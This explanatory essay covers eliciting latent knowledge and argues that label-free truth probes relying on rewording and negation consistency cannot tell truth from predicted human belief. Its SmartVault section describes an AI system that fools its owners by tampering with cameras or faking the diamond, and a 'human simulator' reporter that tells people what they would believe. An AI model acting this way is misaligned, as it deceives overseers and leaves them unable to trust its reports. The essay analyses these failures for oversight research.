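# Why Meaning-Preserving Invariances Cannot Separate Truth from Predicted Human Belief

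## The problem: does a model report what it knows or what people would believe?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, including on questions that people cannot check. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its computation but may not report. For example, a model may have to work out who the culprit is to continue a detective story well, but its answer to a direct question about the culprit need not draw on that work. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem under this name in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety.

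Some proposals use no human judgements. Rewording a statement does not change whether it is true, so researchers look inside the model for a signal that classifies a statement the same way however it is worded. What such a signal can show depends on what else inside the model stays the same under rewording.

### Where labels run out

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict a very large body of text. Then people write sample answers or rate the model's answers, and further training moves the model towards what they wrote or preferred. A label is any such human judgment that training treats as correct.

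Neither training stage optimizes directly for truth. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out that a model trained to imitate human text may learn to repeat common misconceptions, and that a model rewarded for answers that look true may still give false ones when raters can't tell the difference. They attribute the problem to the training objective rather than the model's abilities, so they doubt that larger models alone will fix it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the same failures in current training, which they expect may get worse as models take on tasks where human feedback is less reliable.

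A model may know more than its labellers because it has data they lack, or because it can interpret data they cannot. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) illustrates the first, simpler case with the planet Neptune. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. Galle then had an observation that the others lacked, just as an AI system may have data that its questioner does not. In the paper's second example, a drone streams data to a human operator from its camera and its LiDAR, a laser instrument for measuring distance. The operator has the same data as the drone but cannot make sense of raw LiDAR points, so the drone's software may have far better estimates of the size and distance of the objects around it. In both examples, a fact is "latent"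 when the questioner cannot observe it, whether or not the AI system can.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) suggests that AI's advantage over people will probably come less from computation than from knowing facts about the universe that people have not learned. That would make labelling even harder, because people can sometimes check the result of a hard computation with a short proof, but a regularity that a model has learned from an enormous amount of data may come with nothing comparable to check. Language models already far outdo people on some tasks, such as judging which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task that Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*.

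An example from Friedl and colleagues shows how this affects training. Suppose developers train a system to answer questions about the weather from reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and somebody asks whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the system can make an informed guess. The developers have the same three measurements and no record of sunshine, so any reward they give for the answer "sunny" can depend on the measurements or their own guess from them, but not on whether the sun was shining.

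This is one instance of scalable oversight, which *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) defines as the problem of providing accurate training supervision for increasingly powerful models. Canavan and colleagues distinguish two ways of getting accurate answers where direct supervision fails. Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels, so it cannot copy mistakes from them, and it runs the same way on questions nobody can answer as on questions everybody can. Easy-to-hard generalisation trains the model on questions people can settle, for which good labels are easy to get, and relies on the model generalising to questions they cannot. The central example of the 2021 report shows how easy-to-hard generalisation can go wrong.

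### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has too many sensors and actuators for the owners to operate themselves, so they leave the controls to an AI system and watch the room through a camera. The core of the system is a predictor. Given the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks the action sequence whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

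Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the owners can judge a plan only by its video. A plan can produce a good video by swapping the diamond for a convincing fake, or by tampering with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. Nothing in the search rules out either plan. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because the owners would be adding hardware to protect the diamond from their own security system, and a sufficiently sophisticated plan may defeat every sensor.

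The predictor does contain the missing information. It has to represent the sabotage somewhere in its computation to forecast correctly what a sabotaged camera will show. In this sense, it "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues work with clear cases of knowledge rather than a formal definition. One mark of a clear case is that some feature of the model's computation reliably varies with the fact in question, and the model predicts well because of it.

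Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) proposes adding a second output to the predictor, called the reporter. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Solving ELK means finding a training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation to the original and produces a model with a reporter that meets three conditions. The model must run about as fast as the original, do the original task about as well, and never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. The last condition is the most important, and it applies only to straightforward questions about the world, where nobody would dispute what the words mean.

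The obvious way to train the reporter is to start with easy cases. A weak AI system operates the vault, using plans simple enough for people to follow completely. It may sometimes tamper with the sensors, but so clumsily that everyone notices. People label what happened and train the reporter until its answers match the labels, hoping it will still answer correctly when a stronger system takes over.

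Christiano and colleagues explore what the reporter might have learned by supposing that the predictor and the human labeller each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which probabilities link each variable to those it depends on. The two networks may contain different variables. The predictor's might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The labeller's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

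One possible reporter, the direct translator, answers questions according to what the model itself represents as true. It translates between the networks by finding the predictor's point where the diamond is, looking up which of the labeller's categories contains that point, and answering accordingly. A second possible reporter, the human simulator, answers according to what a person would believe given the evidence that person can see. It takes only the action sequence and the video from the predictor, runs the labeller's own reasoning on them, and reports the conclusion.

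The table follows both through four cases, with the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| What happens | What a person can see | Correct answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing disturbs the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a crude picture taped over the lens | The picture, plainly a picture | No | No | No |
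| A thief takes it after undetectable tampering | The diamond | No | No | Yes |

People can correctly label cases like the first three rows, and on these the two reporters never differ. They therefore have the same loss, the measure of error on the training data that training tries to reduce. Nothing in the data favours either reporter, and which one training would find is an open question. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that translation would be the natural thing to learn, since the predictor has already built up an understanding of the situation, but they worry that simulation also fits the training data perfectly.

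Adding the fourth row to the training data would not help if its label came from someone watching the video. That person would write "yes", the human simulator would match the label, and training would penalise the direct translator for answering correctly. Any mistake of this kind in the labels pushes training towards the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake. If training settles on the human simulator, the owners still have a search procedure that gains from any tampering good enough to fool them.

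Christiano had drawn much the same contrast in blog posts earlier in 2021. He described an "intended" policy, which answers questions honestly and as well as the model can, and an "instrumental" policy, which gives whatever answer will score well in training, for instance by predicting what a human would say. The report's terms have remained in use, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still describes the problem as a choice between a direct translator and a human simulator.

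The human simulator is a plausible possibility for language models. Most of their training consists of predicting what people write, and an internal estimate of what people think would help with that.

### Probes, views and agreement

A reporter can be a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations. These are the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the previous layer's as the model processes text. To build a probe, researchers usually collect statements whose truth is known, record the activations each statement produces, and fit the classifier to separate the true statements from the false ones. This requires labels, so the earlier difficulty returns. If the labels record what people believe, a probe that picks up predicted human belief will fit them at least as well as one that picks up truth.

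Without labels, a training method needs another way to single out one signal among the many in a model's activations. The leading candidate is cross-view agreement, a training objective that rewards matching outputs on different views of the same thing. A view is one version of an input, such as one wording of a statement or one set of observations of a situation.

Two photographs of a kitchen clock, taken at the same moment from opposite corners of the room, differ in angle, glare and background. Suppose a program has to produce one number from each photograph, and the two numbers have to match for thousands of such pairs taken at different hours. Measuring glare would fail. Reading the clock would work, and the program wouldn't need to be given the correct time. But if the clock runs ten minutes slow, both photographs show the same wrong time. The program can still get a perfect score from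 the position of the hands, without any access to the actual time.

With language, the views are usually different wordings. A meaning-preserving transformation changes the wording, language or format of a statement but not the proposition it expresses. "The shop is shut on Sundays", "On Sundays the shop does not open" and a French translation of either are all views of one claim, and a probe for truth should give them the same verdict. Different observations of one situation can also serve as views. The 2021 report considered penalising reporters whose answers were inconsistent across situations.

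### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known label-free probing method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on negation. Burns and colleagues turn each clear-cut yes-or-no question into a contrast pair by completing it once with "yes" and once with "no", so that exactly one version is true. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text ending in "Yes", written x⁺, and another ending in "No", written x⁻. CCS trains a probe to give the two texts confident probabilities that sum to one.

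The method first records the model's activations for both halves. The most conspicuous difference between them is simply that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which is of no interest. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract from each "yes" version the average activations of all the "yes" versions, and do the same for the "no" versions. The probe then takes a weighted sum of the resulting numbers, adds a constant and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The result, p(x), is meant as the probability that the text x is true. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the weights and the constant of the probe, so as to minimise the following quantity, averaged over all the contrast pairs:

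L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency term, penalises any difference between the probability the probe gives the "yes" version and 1 − p(x⁻), where p(x⁻) is the probability it gives the "no" version, because the two probabilities should sum to 1. In effect, the term measures cross-view agreement, treating the two versions as views of the same question.

The second, the confidence term, penalises the smaller probability in each pair, which pushes it towards zero. Burns and colleagues also read this term as the law of excluded middle, the logical rule that every statement is either true or false.

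The method needs both terms. A probe that always output 0.5 would be useless, but it would have no consistency penalty, since 0.5 equals 1 − 0.5. The confidence term adds a penalty of 0.25 on every pair. With the confidence term alone, a probe could output zero for everything without penalty, and the consistency term adds a penalty of 1 in that case. A probe that gives 0.9 to one half of a pair and 0.2 to the other gets a penalty of 0.01 for inconsistency and 0.04 for lack of confidence. Only a probe that gives 1 to one half and 0 to the other gets no penalty.

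The loss is zero whether the probe assigns 1 to x⁺ and 0 to x⁻ or the reverse. A probe that confidently marks every false statement as true therefore has the same loss as one that gets everything right, so minimising the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". To answer a question with the trained probe, Burns and colleagues average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and check whether the result exceeds 0.5. In their tests, they then chose the reading of the scale that better matched the known answers. They also describe a way to choose in principle without labels, using statements joined by "and".

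That ambiguity is a mild case of a more general problem. The formula refers only to probabilities, negation and confidence, so any other signal that flips when "yes" becomes "no" would satisfy it equally well. Burns and colleagues rely on the expectation that few features of a language model other than truth behave this way. A truth-like feature is any internal signal that obeys the consistency rules truth obeys, whether or not it tracks truth. A prediction of human belief is an obvious candidate, because someone who confidently accepts that cats are mammals will also reject the claim that they are not.

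The claim is that agreement across meaning-preserving transformations cannot by itself distinguish a direct translator, which reports what the model knows, from a human simulator, which reports what people would believe, because rewording a statement preserves both its truth and what people would believe about it. If this is right, telling them apart requires either a change that affects truth and predicted belief differently, or evidence other than agreement.

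## Why agreement across rewordings fits both answers equally well

The argument that agreement cannot separate truth from predicted human belief is a short derivation from a few definitions. It is not a published theorem, and it requires no assumptions about how neural networks work.

### Exact rewordings

Let x be a particular wording of a statement, and let m(x) be the proposition it expresses. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "It was in 1932 that the bridge opened" are different values of x with the same m(x). A statement's truth depends only on the proposition it expresses, so its truth value is t(x) = τ(m(x)), where τ is 1 for true propositions and 0 for false ones.

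An idealised human is a simulated person who understands each statement and holds coherent probabilities, but has only human evidence and concepts. This person has a credence in each statement, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Because the person understands the statement, the credence also depends only on the proposition, so b(x) = β(m(x)).

A transformation T preserves meaning when m(Tx) = m(x). It follows that

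t(Tx) = τ(m(Tx)) = τ(m(x)) = t(x)

b(Tx) = β(m(Tx)) = β(m(x)) = b(x)

An agreement loss penalises only the gap between a probe's outputs on a statement x and on its rewording Tx. A probe that outputs the statement's truth t therefore has zero loss on every statement, and so does a probe that outputs predicted human belief b. This holds whether the loss squares the gap or compares fifty rewordings at once. More data of the same kind, such as translations into further languages, doesn't help, because it only adds constraints that t and b both already meet.

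Agreement across rewordings rules out signals that depend on wording, such as sentence length, language or tone. It does not rule out any signal of the form g(m(x)), which depends only on meaning. One such signal might record whether the proposition concerns animals, and another whether a particular political party would endorse it. Truth and idealised human belief are also functions of meaning, so agreement does not rule out either of them.

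A direct translator reports the model's own beliefs, which may be mistaken. The argument still holds if we replace τ with the model's credence, as long as that credence also depends only on the proposition. If the credence changes with the wording, an agreement loss will penalise a direct translator for reporting it accurately.

The argument also idealises people, who in reality sometimes answer differently when a question is reworded. A simulator that copied this inconsistency would have some loss, but training against that loss would push it towards simulating an idealised human who answers consistently, not necessarily towards truth.

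### Negation and the laws of probability

The other common check in label-free methods is negation. Truth satisfies τ(not-p) = 1 − τ(p), and the beliefs of a person with coherent probabilities follow the same rule, β(not-p) = 1 − β(p). The consistency term of CCS is therefore zero for both.

Negation rules out some functions of meaning that rewording does not. For example, a signal for "this proposition concerns animals" gives 1 to both "cats are mammals" and "cats are not mammals". The outputs sum to 2, but the loss requires a sum of 1, so the penalty is 1, the largest possible.

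Adding logical rules about "and", "or" and "if" does not rule out idealised human belief if every coherent probability assignment satisfies those rules. For example, a loss could require that "A and B" never receives a higher probability than A alone. Truth also satisfies such rules, because an assignment of truth values is a probability assignment that uses only 0 and 1. So does any weighted average of truth and idealised belief, such as 0.3t + 0.7b, because an average of coherent probability assignments is coherent. The rules therefore leave a continuous range of candidates from truth to idealised belief.

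CCS also has a confidence term, which penalises a perfectly coherent credence of 0.5 and so is not a coherence check. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that, even with this term, the CCS loss is compatible with arbitrary yes-or-no features. They also expected more sophisticated methods to run into false positives such as "simulations" of what other entities know.

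In spring 2023, a team at the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI and elsewhere built paraphrase agreement into VINC-S, a successor to CCS. The method groups paraphrases of each proposition into a cluster and penalises variance in the probe's scores within the cluster. A second term favours probes whose scores for statements and for their negations move in opposite directions, and a third favours scores that differ widely between clusters. The team could also add a term that uses trusted labels where they exist.

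The team justifies the paraphrase term by saying that "a logically consistent person" who assigns some credence to a statement should assign roughly the same credence to every statement with a similar meaning. They justify the negation term by saying that a consistent person who confidently asserts P should be unlikely to assert not-P. Both observations are correct, and both are about the credences of a coherent person. A probe that recovered those credences, misconceptions included, would satisfy the two terms as intended.

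### Why a simulated person's belief has this form

The premise that needs most support is b(x) = β(m(x)), the claim that a simulated person's belief depends on a statement only through its meaning. Christiano wrote down a formula in 2021 for how an idealised human would answer a question q after making observations ω, for instance after watching a video:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

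Here s is one possible history of the situation, P gives the person's prior probability for each history, and O(s) is what the person would observe if s took place. The person rules out every history that would not have produced the observations ω, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and uses the result to answer the question. The first two steps are Bayesian inference. The function Answer contains the person's understanding of language.

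It follows from Christiano's formula that, with the observations fixed, the person's credence depends only on the proposition, not its wording, and obeys the negation rule. A yes-or-no question picks out the set of histories in which the answer is yes, and the person's credence is the total probability of that set. Two questions with the same meaning pick out the same set, so they receive the same credence. The negated question picks out all the other histories and receives the remaining probability.

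Suppose a video shows a cat on a sofa, and a person watching it assigns probability 0.97 to histories with a real cat and 0.03 to histories with a lifelike toy. The person then gives 0.97 to "There is a cat in the room", "The room contains a cat" and a French translation, and 0.03 to "There is no cat in the room". The AI system has worked out that someone hacked the camera to replay yesterday's footage, so it gives 0.02 to all three wordings and 0.98 to the negation. Both sets of answers are consistent across rewordings, even though they disagree almost completely about whether there is a cat.

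Christiano gave a matching formula for the answer that developers want:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The primes mark the AI system's own histories, probabilities and predictions of what the camera shows, and c translates its histories into the person's terms. The system does its inference with its own understanding of the world and translates only afterwards. Both formulas pass the question q to the same function, Answer, and differ only in the probabilities that Answer receives. Rewording changes only q, so it cannot affect those probabilities.

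Christiano meant the formula as a simple situation that training methods should be able to handle. He did not think human cognition works this way, and he noted that real people make errors and have cognitive limits.

### Four statements

The table compares truth with invented human credences for four statements. Each cell gives the values for the statement, a rewording, and the negation, in that order. For the third statement, we stipulate that the number was even, since nobody could find out.

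| Statement | Truth | Human credence |
|---|---|---|
| Ice floats on water | 1, 1, 0 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 |
| The Moon is larger than the Earth | 0, 0, 1 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 |
| The number of hairs on Napoleon's head when he died was even | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| People use only a tenth of their brains | 0, 0, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 |
| **Average paraphrase penalty** | **0** | **0** |
| **Average negation penalty** | **0** | **0** |

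The paraphrase penalty is the squared difference between the values of the statement and its rewording. The negation penalty is the squared difference between 1 and the sum of the values of the statement and its negation. For the misconception about brains, the penalties in the human column are (0.9 − 0.9)² = 0 and (0.9 + 0.1 − 1)² = 0, and the other rows work the same way.

Either column would serve as a truth detector on the first two statements. But the human column favours neither answer on the hair question and assigns a high probability to the wrong answer on the brain question. People would want an AI system's own view on questions like these, and the penalties are zero there as well. The average of the two columns (0.975, 0.025, 0.75 and 0.45 for the four statements) also has no penalty. It happens to classify all four correctly with a cut-off of 0.5, but the loss does not favour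 it over the human column.

Wen and colleagues measured something similar on the task of judging which of two blog posts a man wrote. Their consistency rule forbade ranking post A both above and below post B. Human labels followed this rule perfectly but were only 60% accurate on the test set and 53.8% accurate on the training set, where guessing would score about 50%. Perfect consistency is not surprising under such a weak rule, but the labels still show that judgements can pass every consistency check applied to them and contain little information about the right answer.

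### Transformations that people vouch for

The argument so far covers transformations that preserve meaning. Designers could try to avoid it by using changes that preserve truth but not meaning, hoping that human belief will change with the meaning. For example, they could replace "George Eliot" with "Mary Ann Evans", the novelist's real name. "George Eliot once lived in Geneva" and "Mary Ann Evans once lived in Geneva" arguably express different propositions, but they have the same truth value.

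The difficulty is that designers include a transformation only if they are confident that it preserves truth. Let A be the original statement and B the transformed one. If a coherent person shares the designers' confidence, the person's credences in A and B can hardly differ:

|P(A) − P(B)| ≤ P(A and B differ in truth value)

The proof takes two lines. Since P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B), and P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not-A), subtracting gives

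P(A) − P(B) = P(A and not-B) − P(B and not-A).

Both terms on the right are nonnegative, so the size of their difference is at most their sum, which is the probability that A and B differ. This inequality is elementary probability theory. Applying it to the transformations designers choose is a further derivation.

Suppose the person is 99% sure that the two Geneva sentences are either both true or both false. The remaining 1% might be split into 0.7% for "only the Eliot sentence is true" and 0.3% for "only the Evans sentence is true". If the person is also 69.5% sure that both are true, their credence is 0.702 in the Eliot sentence and 0.698 in the Evans sentence. These differ by 0.004, within the limit of 0.01, and the squared penalty is 0.000016. The same bound applies to negation. If a person is 99% sure that one sentence is the negation of another, the two credences sum to within 0.01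 of 1.

A truth detector can incur a larger agreement penalty than a predictor of human belief. Suppose the designers' confidence is accurate, so that one transformation in a hundred does change the truth value. A signal that tracks truth perfectly would jump between 0 and 1 on each of those pairs, and its average squared penalty would be 0.01. The idealised human, who gives every pair a 1% chance of differing in truth value, never has a squared penalty above 0.0001. The average penalty for truth is therefore at least a hundred times the penalty for predicted human belief. As with mistaken labels in the SmartVault, the human simulator fits the training data better where people are wrong about it.

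The bound weakens over long chains of transformations. If each of twenty steps has a 1% chance of changing the truth value, a coherent person's credence could move by as much as 0.2 over the whole chain, and a loss that compares only neighbouring steps would barely reflect the drift. But the designers' uncertainty accumulates in the same way, so they could be much less sure that the last statement has the same truth value as the first.

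Rewording a sentence can change a coherent person's credence by no more than their doubt that the rewording preserves truth. To separate truth from belief this way, designers therefore need a rewording that they are confident preserves truth but the simulated person is not. A person who knows what the designers know has almost no doubt, so their credences in the two sentences stay close. Someone who has never heard that George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans may have a great deal of doubt that swapping the names preserves truth, and can coherently give the two Geneva sentences very different credences.

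### What learning from several views can recover

Image recognition researchers have studied a more general version of this problem. They often train a network, called an encoder, to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one picture, such as a crop and a recoloured version. Identifiability theory concerns which hidden factors behind the pictures this training can recover, given unlimited data.

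von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the hidden factors into a block c, called content, which is the same in both views, and a block s, called style, which may change. A view is x = f(c, s), and its altered copy is f(c, s̃), with new values for some of the style factors. They prove that, under certain conditions, training for agreement recovers a representation ĉ = h(c), where h is some invertible function. In other words, the encoder keeps all the information about content and discards everything about style. To prevent the encoder from giving the same output for every picture, the training must also force it to preserve information, for instance by rewarding outputs that are as varied as possible.

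The function h can be any invertible function, so the theorem does not separate one content factor from another. If truth (t) and human belief (b) both belong to the content, a representation consisting of t + b and t − b satisfies the theorem as well as one consisting of t and b. Anyone who knew how t and b were combined could recover both, but neither the sum nor the difference alone gives the truth.

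A typical truth probe outputs a single number, which makes the problem worse. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, an encoder with fewer outputs than the data had content factors learned a mixture of those factors. When it had more outputs than content factors, it used the spare capacity to encode style.

Their experiments with rendered pictures show how this can go wrong. The pictures contain seven kinds of object, such as teapots, cows and dragons, with varying positions, colours and lighting. Cropping should preserve both the kind of object and the background colour, so both ought to count as content. But when the researchers trained an encoder on small crops alone, its outputs predicted the background colour perfectly and the kind of object only 14% of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers also distorted the colours, so that the background colour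 was no longer preserved, the outputs predicted the kind of object perfectly.

The remedy worked because colour distortion changes the background colour but not the kind of object. Applying it to language would require an alteration that changes predicted human belief but not truth. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that the choice of alterations implicitly defines what counts as content. A designer who chooses meaning-preserving rewordings therefore counts both truth and predicted human belief as content, because these rewordings change neither.

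The theorem does not apply exactly to language models. It assumes perfect optimisation on unlimited data and hidden factors that vary continuously, whereas truth takes two values. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), a review of methods that learn from several views, adds that the number of content factors must be known. It also says that when the views are given rather than generated by a designer, as with a text and an existing translation, the conditions are hypotheses that researchers have to argue for case by case. These restrictions limit what agreement can be guaranteed to recover, but they give no reason to expect it to recover more than the shared content. The direct argument from m(x) does not need the theorem.

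### What has to choose between consistent candidates

The problem is worse when there are no views to compare. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied disentanglement, the attempt to learn a representation in which each number corresponds to one hidden factor. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, they proved that independent hidden factors can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new number depends on every original factor, while the probability of each possible observation stays the same. A method that uses only the observations therefore cannot distinguish the original factors from the scrambled ones.

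They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. Random starting values and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. Their proof assumes independent factors, so it does not directly cover truth and human belief, which are strongly correlated, but they expected a similar result for dependent factors. They concluded that disentanglement can work in practice only with inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others, that match the data.

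Christiano and colleagues had used a similar argument when they imagined people comparing a reporter's answers about many situations and looking for suspicious patterns. A dishonest reporter would then have to "look consistent according to the checks that a human can apply". They suspected that it could always do so, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. People seem to choose among consistent stories in other ways, such as by preferring simple models that have worked in the past. Christiano and colleagues called their argument very far from watertight. Friedl and colleagues have since proved that no feedback strategy that depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to make it honest.

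The strongest reply is that some consistency-based methods improve accuracy without labels. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain this success for a family of methods closely related to the one Wen and colleagues used. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the probability the model gives to the whole set. This is the probability of one answer, times the probability of a second answer given the first, and so on through the set. Maximizing coherence therefore does more than produce agreement, because it selects, from the many sets of answers that agree with each other, the one to which the pretrained model gives the highest probability.

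According to Qiu and colleagues, the supervision in these methods is already present in the pretrained model. They consider methods that penalise sets of answers that are improbable under some prior, and prove that the prior closest to the distribution that generated the data gives the best guarantee of worst-case accuracy. They argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation to that distribution available in practice.

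In their theorem, an answer is accurate if it matches one drawn from that data-generating distribution. The guarantee concerns truth if the distribution yields correct answers, but if it yields the answers people would give, a method could meet the guarantee by reproducing human belief. Consistency alone favors neither the truth nor the misconception about brains, so the outcome depends on which one the model assigns higher probability, given all its other answers.

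Without a built-in preference, choosing between the candidates requires data in which they behave differently. Smith (2026), in *Variance Fingerprints*, shows how this can work for images. One encoder might represent a shape's horizontal and vertical positions, and another their sum and difference. If every view preserves both positions, agreement cannot show which representation is right. Smith therefore varies the positions randomly between views, around a stable average, and records how strong the variation is for each image.

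If the horizontal and vertical positions always vary independently and by equal amounts, so do their scaled sum and difference, and the two representations remain indistinguishable. Suppose instead that at strength s the horizontal variance is eˢ and the vertical variance is e²ˢ. At s = 0 both equal 1. At s = 1 they are about 2.7 and 7.4, and the scaled sum and difference are no longer independent, because their covariance is half the gap between the variances, about −2.3. Only the original coordinates stay independent at every strength. Smith proves, for a class of models with normally distributed factors, that the individual factors can be identified if their variances respond differently, and that factors whose variances respond identically can still mix.

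Rewording a claim without changing its meaning changes neither its truth nor idealised belief in it. A transformation that affects truth and predicted human belief differently has to change something other than the wording.

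## What agreement-based methods find in experiments

A test can show whether a label-free method has found truth or predicted human belief only if it uses questions on which the two differ. Most published tests use questions that people can answer correctly, so a probe for either signal would score equally well. The informative tests use questions on which the correct answer differs from a stated opinion, a common misconception or people's guesses.

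### Early results from CCS

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a film review is positive, naming the topic of an article, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and choosing the right ending for a short story. They trained the probe on 60% of the examples, without labels, and tested it on the rest. They put each example into 8 to 13 prompt wordings.

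"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model the question directly and taking the answer it gives the higher probability. After an adjustment that made each answer come out half the time, zero-shot prompting had an average accuracy of 67.2%, compared with 71.2% for CCS and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. These averages exclude the model T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets. CCS was also less sensitive to the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points across wordings, against 6.1 for zero-shot prompting.

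Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models' answers worse without changing the knowledge stored in the models. They put a list of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the Moon. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. A list of correct answers had a similar effect, so the absurd list may have disrupted UnifiedQA's answering in general rather than led it to imitate falsehoods.

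Results on these datasets could not have shown whether a method had found truth or human belief. People can usually tell from a film review whether the reviewer liked the film, so accurate predictions of people's answers would also have scored very well. Burns acknowledged at the time that the paper did not show how to distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say.

### Why any yes-or-no feature fits the CCS loss

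Farquhar and colleagues prove that the CCS loss is compatible with arbitrary features. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. For example, h(q) could be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). They show in Theorem 1 that this probe has the lowest possible loss and that its final answer to each question is h(q).

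To prove it, substitute these values into the two terms of the loss:

Consistency: [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

Confidence: min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0

The confidence term is zero because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is 0. The final answer is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which both equal h(q).

With the animal rule, the probe answers "yes" to "Are cats mammals?" and "no" to "Is gold a metal?". It passes the negation check because it combines the topic with the last word of the text; the topic alone would fail. The probe also answers "yes" to "Are cats reptiles?", so a rule against calling cats both mammals and reptiles would exclude it. That rule would not exclude a probe that tracks the beliefs of a coherent person.

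Theorem 2 extends the result to probes that give intermediate probabilities. Any probe can be altered to give any chosen set of yes-or-no answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's verdict differs from the chosen answer, the alteration replaces each of its two outputs with one minus that output.

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the "yes" version and 0.2 to the "no" version. The average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 is 0.85, so its verdict is "yes". Subtracting each output from 1 gives altered outputs of 0.1 and 0.8. The average of 0.1 and 1 − 0.8 is 0.15, so the verdict becomes "no". The consistency penalty is 0.01 in both cases.

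Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected formula for the confidence penalty. The original favours outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so a probe that had to give every text the same output would do best with 0.4 rather than 0.5. The corrected penalty is the square of the smallest distance between either output and 0 or 1. In the example, it is 0.01 both before and after the change.

A CCS probe is a simple function of the model's activations, so it can find only features that those activations encode in a suitable form. Which of these it finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. Because the theorems do not establish which feature that will be, Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice.

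### Random words and Alice's opinion

Their experiments used three models: Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with two standard label-free methods that don't use logical consistency. Both methods work on the differences between the activations for the two halves of each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which these differences vary most, and k-means divides them into two clusters. The researchers ran each method from 50 random starting points.

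"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" reports an experiment in which either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, was added to the end of each prompt about a film review. With Chinchilla, accuracy at judging the reviews fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. PCA and k-means separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead, as did many of the CCS probes. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the activations contained information about the reviews.

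The effect varied by task and model. On a task about the topics of articles, PCA and k-means still mostly found the correct answers in Chinchilla. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant to the random words. The label-free methods seem to find whichever suitable feature is most prominent, which is sometimes the correct answer.

Another experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and stated her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random to be positive or negative. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. T5-FLAN-XXL showed the effect only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times, and even then some CCS probes still predicted the correct answer.

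This test can distinguish truth from a stated opinion, because the opinion was random. It may not show that the probe represents a person's belief. Each text ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether this last word matched the word in Alice's opinion. Switching the answer changes whether the words match, so a probe that detects matching words can have zero loss.

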